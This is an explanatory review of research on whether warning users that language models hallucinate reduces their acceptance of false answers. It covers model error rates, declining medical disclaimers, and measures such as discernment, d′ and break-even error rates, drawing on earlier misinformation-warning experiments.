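# Whether warning users that language models hallucinate reduces their acceptance of false outputs

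## What a hallucination warning is and how often models are wrong

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be untrue. For example, a model may cite a court case that never took place or give a voter last year's registration deadline. Developers have reduced such errors but not eliminated them, so companies and employers also warn people. A hallucination warning is any notice that a model's answers may be false, from the small print under a chat window to a training course for staff.

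Psychologists have studied warnings about false information for decades, and researchers have more recently begun to test whether warnings about language models lead people to accept fewer false answers. People who stop believing a model entirely will also accept fewer false answers, so a useful experiment must measure how often they accept true ones as well.

### Why a false answer is hard to spot

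Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the experiments on how people handle hallucinations. They define hallucinated information as plausible output that departs from the source, policy or evidence it should be based on. A hallucinated answer can be as fluent, confident and coherent as a correct one, so the wording gives readers little help in telling them apart. The answer may also lack the hesitation that reveals when a human adviser is unsure.

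People who ask a chatbot about a flight or a symptom are also trying to finish a task, and people in cooperative conversation seldom judge whether a statement is true unless prompted. Asking the model to explain its answer may not help. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations can make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, because an explained answer feels complete without being any easier to check.

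Many errors are also small. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 current models questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A language model that sorted the failures classed 40% of them as off by one or wrong in a single element, and a second model put the share at 32%. Few failed answers expressed doubt. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The second model found less hedging but ranked the companies in the same order.

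### The forms a warning takes

The most familiar form is the disclaimer, a short notice displayed permanently in the product. The standard example is "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and experimenters have used that wording in trials. It warns people that some answers may be false but leaves them to work out which, since the same notice appears with correct and false answers. Blanchard and colleagues count such notices among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but find the evidence for them weak and mixed.

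A caution can also appear inside the answer, where the model writes that it is an AI, that it is unsure, or that it is not qualified to give medical advice. Unlike a standing notice, these cautions vary from answer to answer, so they could in principle signal errors if models hedge more when they are wrong. Kelly and colleagues labelled only the failed answers, so they do not know whether cautions were less common in the correct ones.

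A briefing is a longer explanation that people read or attend before they use the model. It may describe the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, such as those about precise figures, citations or policy details. This makes it more specific than a disclaimer, but users still have to remember it and recognise a risky answer when one appears.

The narrowest form of warning is a flag on a particular claim. Some experimental interfaces highlight words in which the model has little confidence, while others show a notice that no source data exist for an answer. With a flag, readers don't have to decide where to look, but a person or program must first identify the doubtful claims. A poor detector will mark true statements and miss false ones. Blanchard and colleagues also doubt that organisations would voluntarily add such flags to their own chatbots.

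Organisations have a legal reason to warn people, although warnings appear to give only limited protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. Courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents with fabricated citations, treating the fault as a failure to check. Blanchard and colleagues read these cases to mean that responsibility depends on how people verified the output, and that warning of possible errors does not remove it.

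### How often current models err

Published error rates for late 2026 range from about 2% to well over 50%. Much of that variation comes from using different denominators.

The highest figures measure how often models guess when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) runs AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either got wrong or declined to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published in November, reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The firm's October post on Gemini 4 Carbon reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

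None of these numbers is the chance that an answer is false, which is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that answers 60 questions in 100 correctly and answers half of the other 40 falsely has a hallucination rate of 50% but an error rate of 20%. Even that error rate applies only to this test. Its makers revised it in October to remove questions that models had come to answer easily, so earlier scores are based on a different set of questions.

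A low hallucination rate does not mean that a model knows much, either. In an earlier listing in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy, 67%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of all models in November but still guessed on most of the questions it missed. Users of such a model will run into fewer gaps in its knowledge, but when they do, it will usually give a wrong answer.

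Kelly and colleagues measured the share of single attempts that failed, which is closer to an ordinary error rate. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the 544 questions correctly on one try, and the weakest of the 18 answered 69% correctly. The researchers had kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these results overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general. The models also had no search or other tools. Errors in perceiving pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

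Their main measure was much stricter. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and estimated how often a model would get all four right on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers. The top five models averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2% of the time on a single try but scored 63.0% on this measure. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. This matters for warnings because people also learn from their own experience with a chatbot, and a chatbot that has answered a question correctly several times may still get it wrong the next time.

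The nearest evidence for ordinary use comes from a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search summaries. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it before the American midterm elections of November 2026, and the testers copied their questions word for word from popular Google searches. According to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. Across all the election questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were incorrect or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

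An earlier test gave a far higher figure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The two tests were five months apart and used different questions, services and graders, so the difference between 36% and 5.1% does not show that chatbots improved. Both tests count a long answer with one wrong date the same as an answer that is wrong throughout.

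A model's error rate is also different from the error rate of the people using it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical study in which members of the public worked through clinical scenarios with help from leading models. The participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and did no better than people using their ordinary resources. The problem arose in the interaction between the person and the model, so testing the model alone would not have caught it.

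### The decline of medical disclaimers

Language models have become less likely to add their own disclaimers to medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 medical questions, three times each. The questions were drawn from what patients search for online. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if the model stated its own limits, such as being an AI or not being qualified to give medical advice; advice to see a doctor did not count. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to an average of 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

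The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one unusually cautious model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, accounts for most of the 2024 average. The 2025 figure is more reliable because none of the four models from that year exceeded 2.1%.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their figures for individual models do not support the second number. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers on chest X-rays and to about a quarter of those on mammograms and skin photographs. A plain average of the four 2025 models, the method that reproduces their yearly figures for text, is about 10%, which is still a decline. OpenAI's and xAI's newest models had dropped the disclaimers altogether. Models that read the images more accurately tended to add fewer disclaimers.

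Whether the trend has held depends on the developer. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. A language model, checked against human coders, found a disclaimer of this kind in 11% of the answers. Twenty-one models included one in fewer than 2% of answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 onwards stayed at or below 1% and Anthropic's at or below 5%, so the disclaimer remains rare in both companies' models. Some other developers' recent models still use it often. For example, xAI's Grok 4.6 added one to about 40% of its answers to patients and caregivers. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across model generations.

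The 11% cannot be added to the earlier series as evidence that disclaimers returned. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers on mental health. In the later study, a model of the same name gave disclaimers in 4% to 24% of its answers, depending on whether the question came from a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. A gap that large within one model probably comes from differences in the questions and in how disclaimers were counted.

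Advice to consult a professional has persisted much more than disclaimers have, appearing in 85% of the answers that Flathers and colleagues collected. Unlike a disclaimer, this advice doesn't mention that the answer might be wrong, but it does send the reader to someone who could catch an error. Both teams queried the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so neither count includes the standing notice that a chatbot displays in its window. When a model no longer writes a caution, that notice may be the only warning of error a patient sees.

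### When a warning succeeds

A warning succeeds if people accept fewer false answers without rejecting many true ones. It can reduce over-reliance (following a model when it is wrong) but cause under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). Researchers therefore distinguish a better ability to tell true from false (sensitivity) from a general tendency to disbelieve (response bias).

How much under-reliance is tolerable depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a notice makes people ten percentage points less likely to accept any answer, true or false. If 13.9% of answers are wrong, as on the October voting questions, then out of every 100 answers, people accept about 1.4 fewer false ones and about 8.6 fewer true ones. If a share *e* of answers is false, the notice leads people to reject (1 − *e*)/*e* additional true answers for every additional false one. That ratio is about six for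 the voting questions and nearly nineteen for election questions as a whole, where 5.1% of answers are wrong.

Doubting a true answer and trusting a false one may not be equally harmful. A voter who doubts a correct polling date loses a few minutes looking it up, while one who trusts a wrong date may miss the chance to vote, so six needless checks might be worthwhile to catch one wrong date. The warning is harder to justify where checking is slow or where people who doubt an answer give up on the question. The tradeoff also depends on how often the product is wrong. If a chatbot gets one voting answer in three wrong, the same notice would lead users to doubt only two true answers for each false one.

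## How to measure whether a warning helps

The simplest way to test a warning is to show people false statements, warn half of the people, and count how many statements each group believes. Misinformation researchers have often used this design, but *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that it proves little. Without true statements in the test, researchers can't tell whether warned people noticed the mistakes or came to doubt everything.

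Guay and colleagues re-analysed seven recent studies and found that some interventions significantly lowered people's ratings of false headlines but lowered their ratings of true headlines just as much.

### Discernment

Guay and colleagues recommend showing people both true and false items and measuring discernment, the average rating of the true items minus the average rating of the false ones. A warning improves discernment if this gap is wider among people who were warned than among those who weren't. Researchers should also look at the true and false items separately, because the gap can widen in opposite ways. A warning might lower belief in both kinds of item, but more in the false ones, or raise belief in both, but more in the true ones.

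The same gap between acceptance of true and false items can also describe very different readers. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of experiments on how people judge news, gives a hypothetical example. In one study, people accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news. In another, they accept 80% and 50%. Discernment is 30 points in both, but the errors are mostly rejected true news in the first and mostly believed false news in the second. The meta-analysis therefore also measures the difference between people's errors on true and false news, which it calls "skepticism bias."

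### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory separates two things a warning can change, sensitivity and response bias. It assumes that each answer seems more or less believable to the reader, who accepts any answer above a personal threshold. True answers seem more believable on average, but some false answers seem more believable than some true ones. Sensitivity is the difference in average believability between true and false answers, and response bias is the position of the threshold.

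Let *H* be the share of true answers that people accept and *F* the share of false answers that they accept. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that *z*(50%) = 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Then:

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

c = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A d′ of zero means people accept true and false answers equally often. A positive c means they lean towards rejecting answers, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting them. The formulas assume that impressions of true and of false answers vary by the same amount. In both of the meta-analysis's hypothetical studies d′ is 0.84, but c is 0.42 in the one with sceptical readers and −0.42 in the other.

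Measured d′ values can be much lower. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, the median d′ was 0.25 for people who received no tips and 0.40 for those who received specific tips. A reader with no leaning toward accepting or rejecting items would accept 55% of true items and 45% of false ones at a d′ of 0.25, and 58% of true items and 42% of false ones at 0.40.

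Two warnings can look equally good if researchers count only the false answers that users accept. In an invented example, a company's staff accept 80% of a chatbot's true answers and 50% of its false ones when they get no warning. Some staff then receive a list of the kinds of answer the chatbot tends to get wrong, while others receive a notice telling them not to trust AI.

| | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Discernment | d′ | c |
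|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| List of typical errors | 78% | 40% | 38 points | 1.03 | −0.26 |
| Blunt notice | 72% | 40% | 32 points | 0.84 | −0.16 |

Both warnings cut the acceptance of false answers by ten percentage points. The list made staff better at telling true from false, and also slightly more cautious. The blunt notice only made them more reluctant to accept any answer. Discernment, the gap between the percentages of true and false answers accepted, still rose by two points among staff who saw the notice, because that gap can widen when people become more doubtful without getting better at telling true from false. A small gain in discernment is therefore weak evidence until researchers have also calculated d′. *Re-examining the bad news game* re-analysed trials of an online game meant to build resistance to misinformation, and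 found that most had results like those of the blunt notice.

These statistics need enough items to be reliable. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* used four true news items and only two false ones, so each participant could score only 0, 50 or 100% on the false items. Participants correctly identified 79.2% of the false items and 47.2% of the true ones. The published d′ is 0.33, but putting those two averages into the formula gives about 0.74. The published c is −0.23, which indicates a leaning towards calling items false, because the researchers counted a correctly identified false item as a hit. Comparing c across trials requires checking which response the researchers counted as a hit in each one.

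Gawronski, Nahon and Ng point out in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that people set a lower threshold for accepting information that fits what they already believe (myside bias). A warning could lower average acceptance mainly by giving people a reason to dismiss answers they dislike. To detect this, researchers need true and false items on both sides of a question, so that they can calculate the threshold, c, separately for answers that fit people's beliefs and answers that don't.

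### The break-even error rate

Neither d′ nor c takes account of how often the model is wrong, which decides whether a warning does more good than harm. As before, let *e* be the share of answers that are false, but suppose now that a warning cuts the acceptance of false answers by *a* percentage points and the acceptance of true answers by a different amount, *b* points. For every 100 answers people see, it prevents them from accepting *e* × *a* false ones and causes them to reject (1 − *e*) × *b* true ones. If both errors cost the same, the warning helps only when

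*e* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × *b*

Moving the terms with *e* to one side gives *e* × (*a* + *b*) > *b*, and so

*e* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

For the list of typical errors, *a* is 10 and *b* is 2, so the break-even error rate is 2/12, or about 17%. For the blunt notice, *b* is 8 and the break-even rate is 44%. On the October voting questions, where 13.9% of the answers were wrong, even the list would cause slightly more errors than it prevented. Out of every 100 answers, staff would accept about 1.4 fewer false ones and 1.7 fewer true ones. If a third of the answers were wrong, as Claude's were on those questions, the list would prevent 3.3 errors per 100 answers and cause 1.3.

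The two errors rarely cost the same. Guay and colleagues point out that the ordinary measure of discernment silently assumes they do, and ask researchers to state their weights before the experiment begins. If accepting a false answer is *k* times as costly as rejecting a true one, the rule becomes

*e* > *b* / (*k* × *a* + *b*)

With *k* at 10, the list pays off once 2% of answers are wrong, and the blunt notice once 7.4% are. The rule also works in reverse, to find how much worse a false answer must be before a warning is worthwhile:

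| Share of answers that are false | Smallest *k* at which the list helps | Smallest *k* at which the blunt notice helps |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 13.9% | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 5.1% | 3.7 | 15 |
| 1% | 20 | 79 |

The same warning becomes harder to justify as models err less often, because halving an already low error rate roughly doubles the *k* it requires. A notice that helped users of an early chatbot could harm users of its successor, even if they responded to it in the same way. A warning may still be justified when the stakes are high. A wrong drug dose can easily be 79 times as harmful as an unnecessary call to a pharmacist, but a wrong film recommendation can't be that much worse than an unnecessary check.

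*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) models people who form their own view before seeing advice from an AI system. When the person and the system are about equally accurate, a neutral response bias gives the best results. It is better to lean towards accepting the advice when the system is more accurate than the person, and towards rejecting it when the system is less accurate. In one of the paper's ten datasets, a program that detected fake hotel reviews was right 87% of the time, while people working alone were right 51% of the time. People would have done better there by taking more of the program's advice, so a warning that made them more doubtful would have lowered their accuracy.

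Across all ten datasets, people who disagreed with the system switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. By the formulas above, d′ is about 0.43 and c about 0.63. These people were already reluctant to follow advice, and they were poor at telling when it was right. But most of the systems were classifiers for tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, and chatbot users may instead be inclined to follow advice.

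### Measures of reliance on advice

The break-even rule counts every rejected false answer as a gain, but a person who rejects one may fall back on a wrong guess of their own. Researchers can check for this by having people answer a question alone, showing them the model's advice and then letting them revise. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures on this procedure:

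- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person kept their own answer.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, because someone who gives the same answer throughout may have relied on the advice or ignored it. Counting how often people end up agreeing with correct advice would treat these coincidences as good judgement.

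Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, adapted these measures to language models in a trial of three interventions, including a disclaimer. Their questions had five options, so a person and the model could be wrong in different ways. They count a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance. They also combine the two measures into an appropriate reliance ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = relative reliance on the model / (1 − relative self-reliance)

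One measure is the rate at which people follow correct advice divided by the rate at which they follow incorrect advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow the model equally often whether it is right or wrong, and a higher ratio means that they follow it more often when it is right.

The two rates correspond to *H* and *F*, measured only where person and model disagree, so the ratio is *H*/*F* and can change when people become more doubtful of all advice. If the percentages in the invented example came from such disagreements, the ratio would be 1.6 without a warning, 1.95 with the list and 1.8 with the blunt notice. The blunt notice raises the ratio without making anyone better at telling good advice from bad, so a higher ratio alone does not show that a warning improved people's judgement.

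When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 400, sees the model suggest 600 and settles on 500 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that the average weight in studies of advice is typically about 0.3. It also notes that an average can make it look as if everyone moved a third of the way when some people adopted the advice completely and others ignored it.

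The measure can also produce extreme values when the advice is close to the first guess. One of Bo and colleagues' participants guessed 600, saw advice of 544 and answered 4,480, for a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues dropped weights below −5 or above 5, while *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a trial with dermatologists, capped them at −1 and 1. Researchers who turn the weight into a yes-or-no measure of reliance must also choose a cutoff. In Bo and colleagues' estimation task, 79.7% of trials counted as reliance if any noticeable move towards the advice was enough, but 32.7% did if people had to adopt it almost entirely.

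Descriptions of an adviser affect this weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. A warning that a model makes mistakes is a description of this kind. But the weight of advice does not depend on whether the advice was right, so a fall in it could mean that people's judgements got better or worse.

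*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that accepting a false answer is not always over-reliance. A person who has no way to check a model that is right 95% of the time does best by accepting all its answers, including the 5% that are false. The paper instead measures the difference in payoff between people and an ideal decision-maker with the same information, so some errors can count more than others.

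Suppose participants would earn 70 points by always following either their own judgment or the model, whichever is better on average. An ideal decision-maker who chose case by case would earn 80. One who had to follow the model as often as the participants did, but could choose the best occasions, would earn 77. The participants earn 71. Of the ten points that good choices could add, they lose three by following the model too often or too rarely and six by following it on the wrong occasions. These losses correspond roughly to response bias and sensitivity, respectively.

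Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 reported over-reliance but only 8 reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Many experiments also asked people how much they trusted the system, but their answers don't show whether they followed it when it was right. Nearly all the measures require an answer to be either correct or incorrect and people to either accept or reject it, so they suit a diagnosis better than a page of chatbot text with one wrong date.

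### How asking for a judgement changes the result

Trials that measure discernment usually ask people how accurate each item is. This question already works as a mild warning because it prompts people to look for errors. Chatbot users are rarely asked it.

Gawronski and colleagues describe an experiment in which Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans judged political information. Participants distinguished true items from false ones with high accuracy when asked whether each was true, but when asked whether they would share it, they were as likely to choose false items as true ones. They were also more reluctant to share an item than to call it true, but this caution did not make them more accurate. People share political news for reasons other than its truth, and relying on a chatbot's answer is a different decision from sharing news. Still, people who can judge accuracy when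 asked to may not use that ability when they are thinking about something else.

Trials that ask participants to rate the accuracy of answers probably overstate how well ordinary users notice errors, because the request itself encourages participants to look for them. These trials may also understate the effect of a warning, because the unwarned group gets the same request. On the other hand, participants probably read a notice more attentively than someone who has scrolled past it for months, which would make the warning look more effective than it is.

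Reliance trials may also make participants think harder than they would in ordinary use. Bo and colleagues note that making people answer a question before they see the model's answer forces them to think. Many real users don't do this, because they turn to a chatbot when they have no answer of their own. Bo and colleagues also note that participants who suspect researchers are studying their reliance may become more careful.

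In that trial the advice was also wrong about half the time, by design. At that error rate, even the blunt notice in the invented example would pass the break-even test. At the 5.1% error rate measured on election questions, it would fail unless accepting a false answer did about 15 times as much harm as doubting a true one. If researchers publish the acceptance rates for true and false answers separately, readers can correct for this using the error rate of the product they use. The correction is only approximate, because people who see many errors during a trial may react more strongly to a warning than people who seldom see errors.

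## General and specific warnings about misinformation

In the decades before chatbots, psychologists tested warnings about newspapers, lists of trivia and other witnesses' accounts of a crime. General warnings, like the disclaimer under a chat window, told people that some of the information might be false without saying which part. Specific warnings named the claim, source, technique or kind of error to watch for.

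A warning could make people accept fewer false statements in at least three ways. They might read more critically and notice the errors. They might trust the source less and discount whatever it tells them. Or they might take in a false claim as usual but doubt it when they later recall it. With chatbots, critical reading can improve sensitivity, but only in readers who know enough to spot an error. Distrust of the chatbot mostly shifts response bias, because the same chatbot also supplies the true statements.

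### Reading more critically

People believe a statement more readily if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, suspected that experimenters had been underestimating this effect because they often tell participants at the start that some of the statements are false. People reading the news seldom get such a general warning.

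In the first experiment, 220 students read 36 trivia claims. Half were true, such as the claim that kava comes from the root of the pepper plant, and half were false, such as the claim that a triathlon begins with cycling. About half the students were warned beforehand that half the claims were false. Three to six days later, all the students judged the same 36 claims mixed with 36 new ones, with no warning. The other two experiments used online workers and a 20-minute delay, and added groups who saw the warning only immediately before the final judgements.

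| Share of repeated claims judged true | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 70% | 78% | – |
| Warning only before the final judgements | – | 80% | 76% |
| Warning before the first reading | 60% | 65% | 61% |

Participants in every group judged between 46% and 53% of the new claims true. Without a warning, reading a claim once beforehand raised acceptance, compared with new claims, by 19 percentage points in the first experiment and 31 in the second. A warning before the first reading cut those gains to 9 and 12 points. In the second and third experiments, this group saw the warning again before the final judgements, but the repeat can't explain the smaller gains, since a warning given only at that stage had no effect.

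The warned participants were no better at telling true claims from false ones, however. Jalbert and colleagues found no consistent difference in d′, a measure of this ability, between the groups. In the only comparison of repeated claims that reached significance, people who saw the warning before reading did slightly worse, with a d′ of 0.07 against 0.22. Participants had little chance to do better because the researchers had picked trivia that people in earlier tests judged true between 35% and 65% of the time, so few could have known the answers. Warned participants gave less credit to familiar claims, whether true or false.

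Because half the claims were false, the warned participants' doubts led them to reject about as many extra true claims as false ones. Chatbots are right far more than half the time, so the same reaction would make their users reject many more true answers than false ones.

Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) describe experiments in which Brashier and colleagues asked participants to act as fact-checkers while they read false statements. This eliminated the effect of repetition, but only for statements on which participants had relevant knowledge. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, similarly ran two experiments on news headlines with 575 participants. Judging a headline's accuracy when they first saw it weakened the effect of that exposure on their later judgements.

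Judging the truth of statements on first reading modestly reduces the illusory truth effect on average. In a meta-analysis that Jalbert and colleagues cite, the effect was 0.45 standard deviations when people made these judgments and 0.62 when they didn't. A disclaimer requires even less of people than these experiments did.

### Trusting the source less

Some researchers have tried discrediting the source of a claim instead of asking people to examine the claim. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, did this immediately after the source had made a false claim. In their first experiment, 292 participants each read five invented news articles. In one, a health researcher claimed that a blood pressure drug called Cendexyl also treated menopause symptoms. Some participants saw the claim go unchallenged. Others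 also read a gynaecologist's statement that it was false, her disclosure that the drug's maker had funded the researcher, or both. A final group read a version without the claim.

After working on a puzzle for a minute, participants rated statements such as whether health insurance should cover Cendexyl for menopause. The researchers used these ratings to score reliance on the false claim from 0 to 10. Across all the articles, reliance averaged 6.87 when the claim went unchallenged and 4.11 when the article left it out. Disclosing the conflict of interest reduced reliance to 5.17, and the correction reduced it to 4.62. If the claim's influence is the difference between 6.87 and 4.11, the disclosure removed about 62% of it and the correction about 82%. Together they reduced reliance to 4.17, which was statistically indistinguishable from the score without the claim.

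Those figures probably overstate the effect of distrust alone, because every challenge in the experiment, including the attack on the source, also told readers to disregard the original information. Some of the 62% may come from people following that instruction.

In the second experiment, Ecker and colleagues tested 564 participants to see whether distrust of a source spreads to its new claims, for example that a different drug relieved the symptoms of polycystic ovary syndrome. Belief in a person's new claims averaged 5.86 out of 10 when nobody had challenged that person. It fell to 4.60 after an article revealed a conflict of interest and to 4.10 after one described a history of false claims. News outlets lost a similar amount of trust. Participants had no way of knowing whether the new claims were true, so the drop reflects a general unwillingness to believe the source rather than better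 judgement. If a chatbot's users reacted in this way, they would also doubt its correct answers.

A hallucination warning also tells people only that a model makes mistakes, which is a milder accusation than saying it has a motive to mislead them. Ecker and colleagues describe an earlier study by Barnes and colleagues in which revealing a scientist's conflict of interest or past fraud reduced belief in the scientist's claims as much as challenging the claims directly, but calling the scientist sloppy had no effect. In eyewitness experiments by Echterhoff and colleagues, however, participants resisted another witness's account about equally well whether that witness's competence or neutrality had been attacked. It is therefore uncertain whether a warning that a model "can make mistakes" lowers trust enough to change what people accept.

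A news outlet may be a closer comparison for a chatbot than a single person is. Ecker and colleagues expected readers to forgive an outlet's poor record more easily, because outlets publish a lot of work by many authors and cover developing events. As they expected, describing a history of false claims lowered an outlet's credibility rating less (from 6.48 to 4.48) than a person's (from 6.56 to 3.59). People may make similar allowances for a chatbot that answers questions on every subject, although the experiment didn't include one.

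Labels that rate news sources have also had mixed results. Kim and colleagues found that a poor reputation rating made invented headlines less believable. Aslett and colleagues tested credibility badges in a field experiment and found that they did not change people's belief in either true or false claims from low-quality sources. The field experiment is closer to ordinary use, where people can ignore a badge.

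### Discounting a claim at recall

People who accept that a claim was false may continue to reason from it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert, participants read that a warehouse fire had started near a closet full of volatile materials, and later that the closet had been empty. They remembered the correction, but when asked about the fire, they still attributed its intensity to the volatile materials or suggested that the insurer might refuse to pay because of negligence.

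Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, tested whether a forewarning would stop people from relying on misinformation after it had been corrected. They gave 125 students 14 messages about a minibus accident. An early message described the passengers as elderly people returning to their nursing home. For most students, a later message said that the passengers were not elderly. After 15 minutes on an unrelated task, the students answered questions such as why it had been hard to get people out of the bus. The researchers counted answers that relied on the passengers being old, such as that they were frail.

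Before the story, students in the general-warning group were told that the media sometimes fail to check facts before publishing and were asked to read carefully. Students in the specific-warning group were told that people keep relying on information after its retraction. Their examples were the continuing belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and jurors' use of evidence that a court has ruled inadmissible. They were then asked to answer without relying on outdated information. Another group received no warning but learned that the passengers were actually college hockey players on their way home from a victory party.

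| What students read | Average references to elderly passengers |
|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.06 |
| Retraction only | 4.04 |
| General warning and retraction | 3.36 |
| Specific warning and retraction | 2.12 |
| Retraction that named the real passengers | 2.22 |

Each group had only 25 students, and the retraction alone made no significant difference. Adding the general warning did not significantly improve on it. The specific warning cut references to the retracted information by almost half compared with the retraction alone, which was about as effective as naming the real passengers, the most reliable remedy until then. Warned students remembered as many facts about the accident and wrote as much as the others, which suggests that they had not become cautious about everything.

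In a second experiment, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang gave 42 students both the specific warning and the retraction that named the hockey players. References fell to 1.04 on average, but 17 of the 42 students still made at least one, while students who read about hockey players from the beginning made none. The researchers asked 17 students afterwards whether they had believed the correction. The ten who had believed it made 1.30 references on average and the seven who doubted it made 1.29, so disbelief doesn't explain the errors.

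According to Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, a warning probably helps people mark a claim as outdated when they see the retraction and check their memory more carefully when they answer questions. Both steps depend on somebody retracting the claim, so the experiment is most relevant to chatbot users who later learn that an answer was wrong, such as an analyst who builds a forecast on a market figure and then finds out it was invented. It is less relevant to warnings about false answers that nobody has yet corrected.

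In eyewitness research, people have the harder task of working out for themselves which details were false. Participants typically watch a staged crime or accident, read an account of it that contains some false details, and then answer questions about what they saw. Many report the false details as part of the original event. In an early study by Greene, Flynn and Loftus (1982), some participants learned that the police cadet who wrote the account was inexperienced, so parts of it might be inaccurate. Learning this before reading the account reduced these errors but did not eliminate them, and learning it afterwards made no difference.

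Later studies found more benefit from warnings given after people had seen the misinformation. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) pooled 25 papers in which researchers warned participants just before the memory test. In experiments that compared warned and unwarned groups directly, the warning reduced the misinformation effect, expressed as an odds ratio, to 43% of its size in unwarned groups. Unwarned participants accepted 42.3% of the suggested false details, and warned participants accepted 28.5%. People who had never read those details chose them 17.7% and 19.5% of the time, so some influence remained after the warning.

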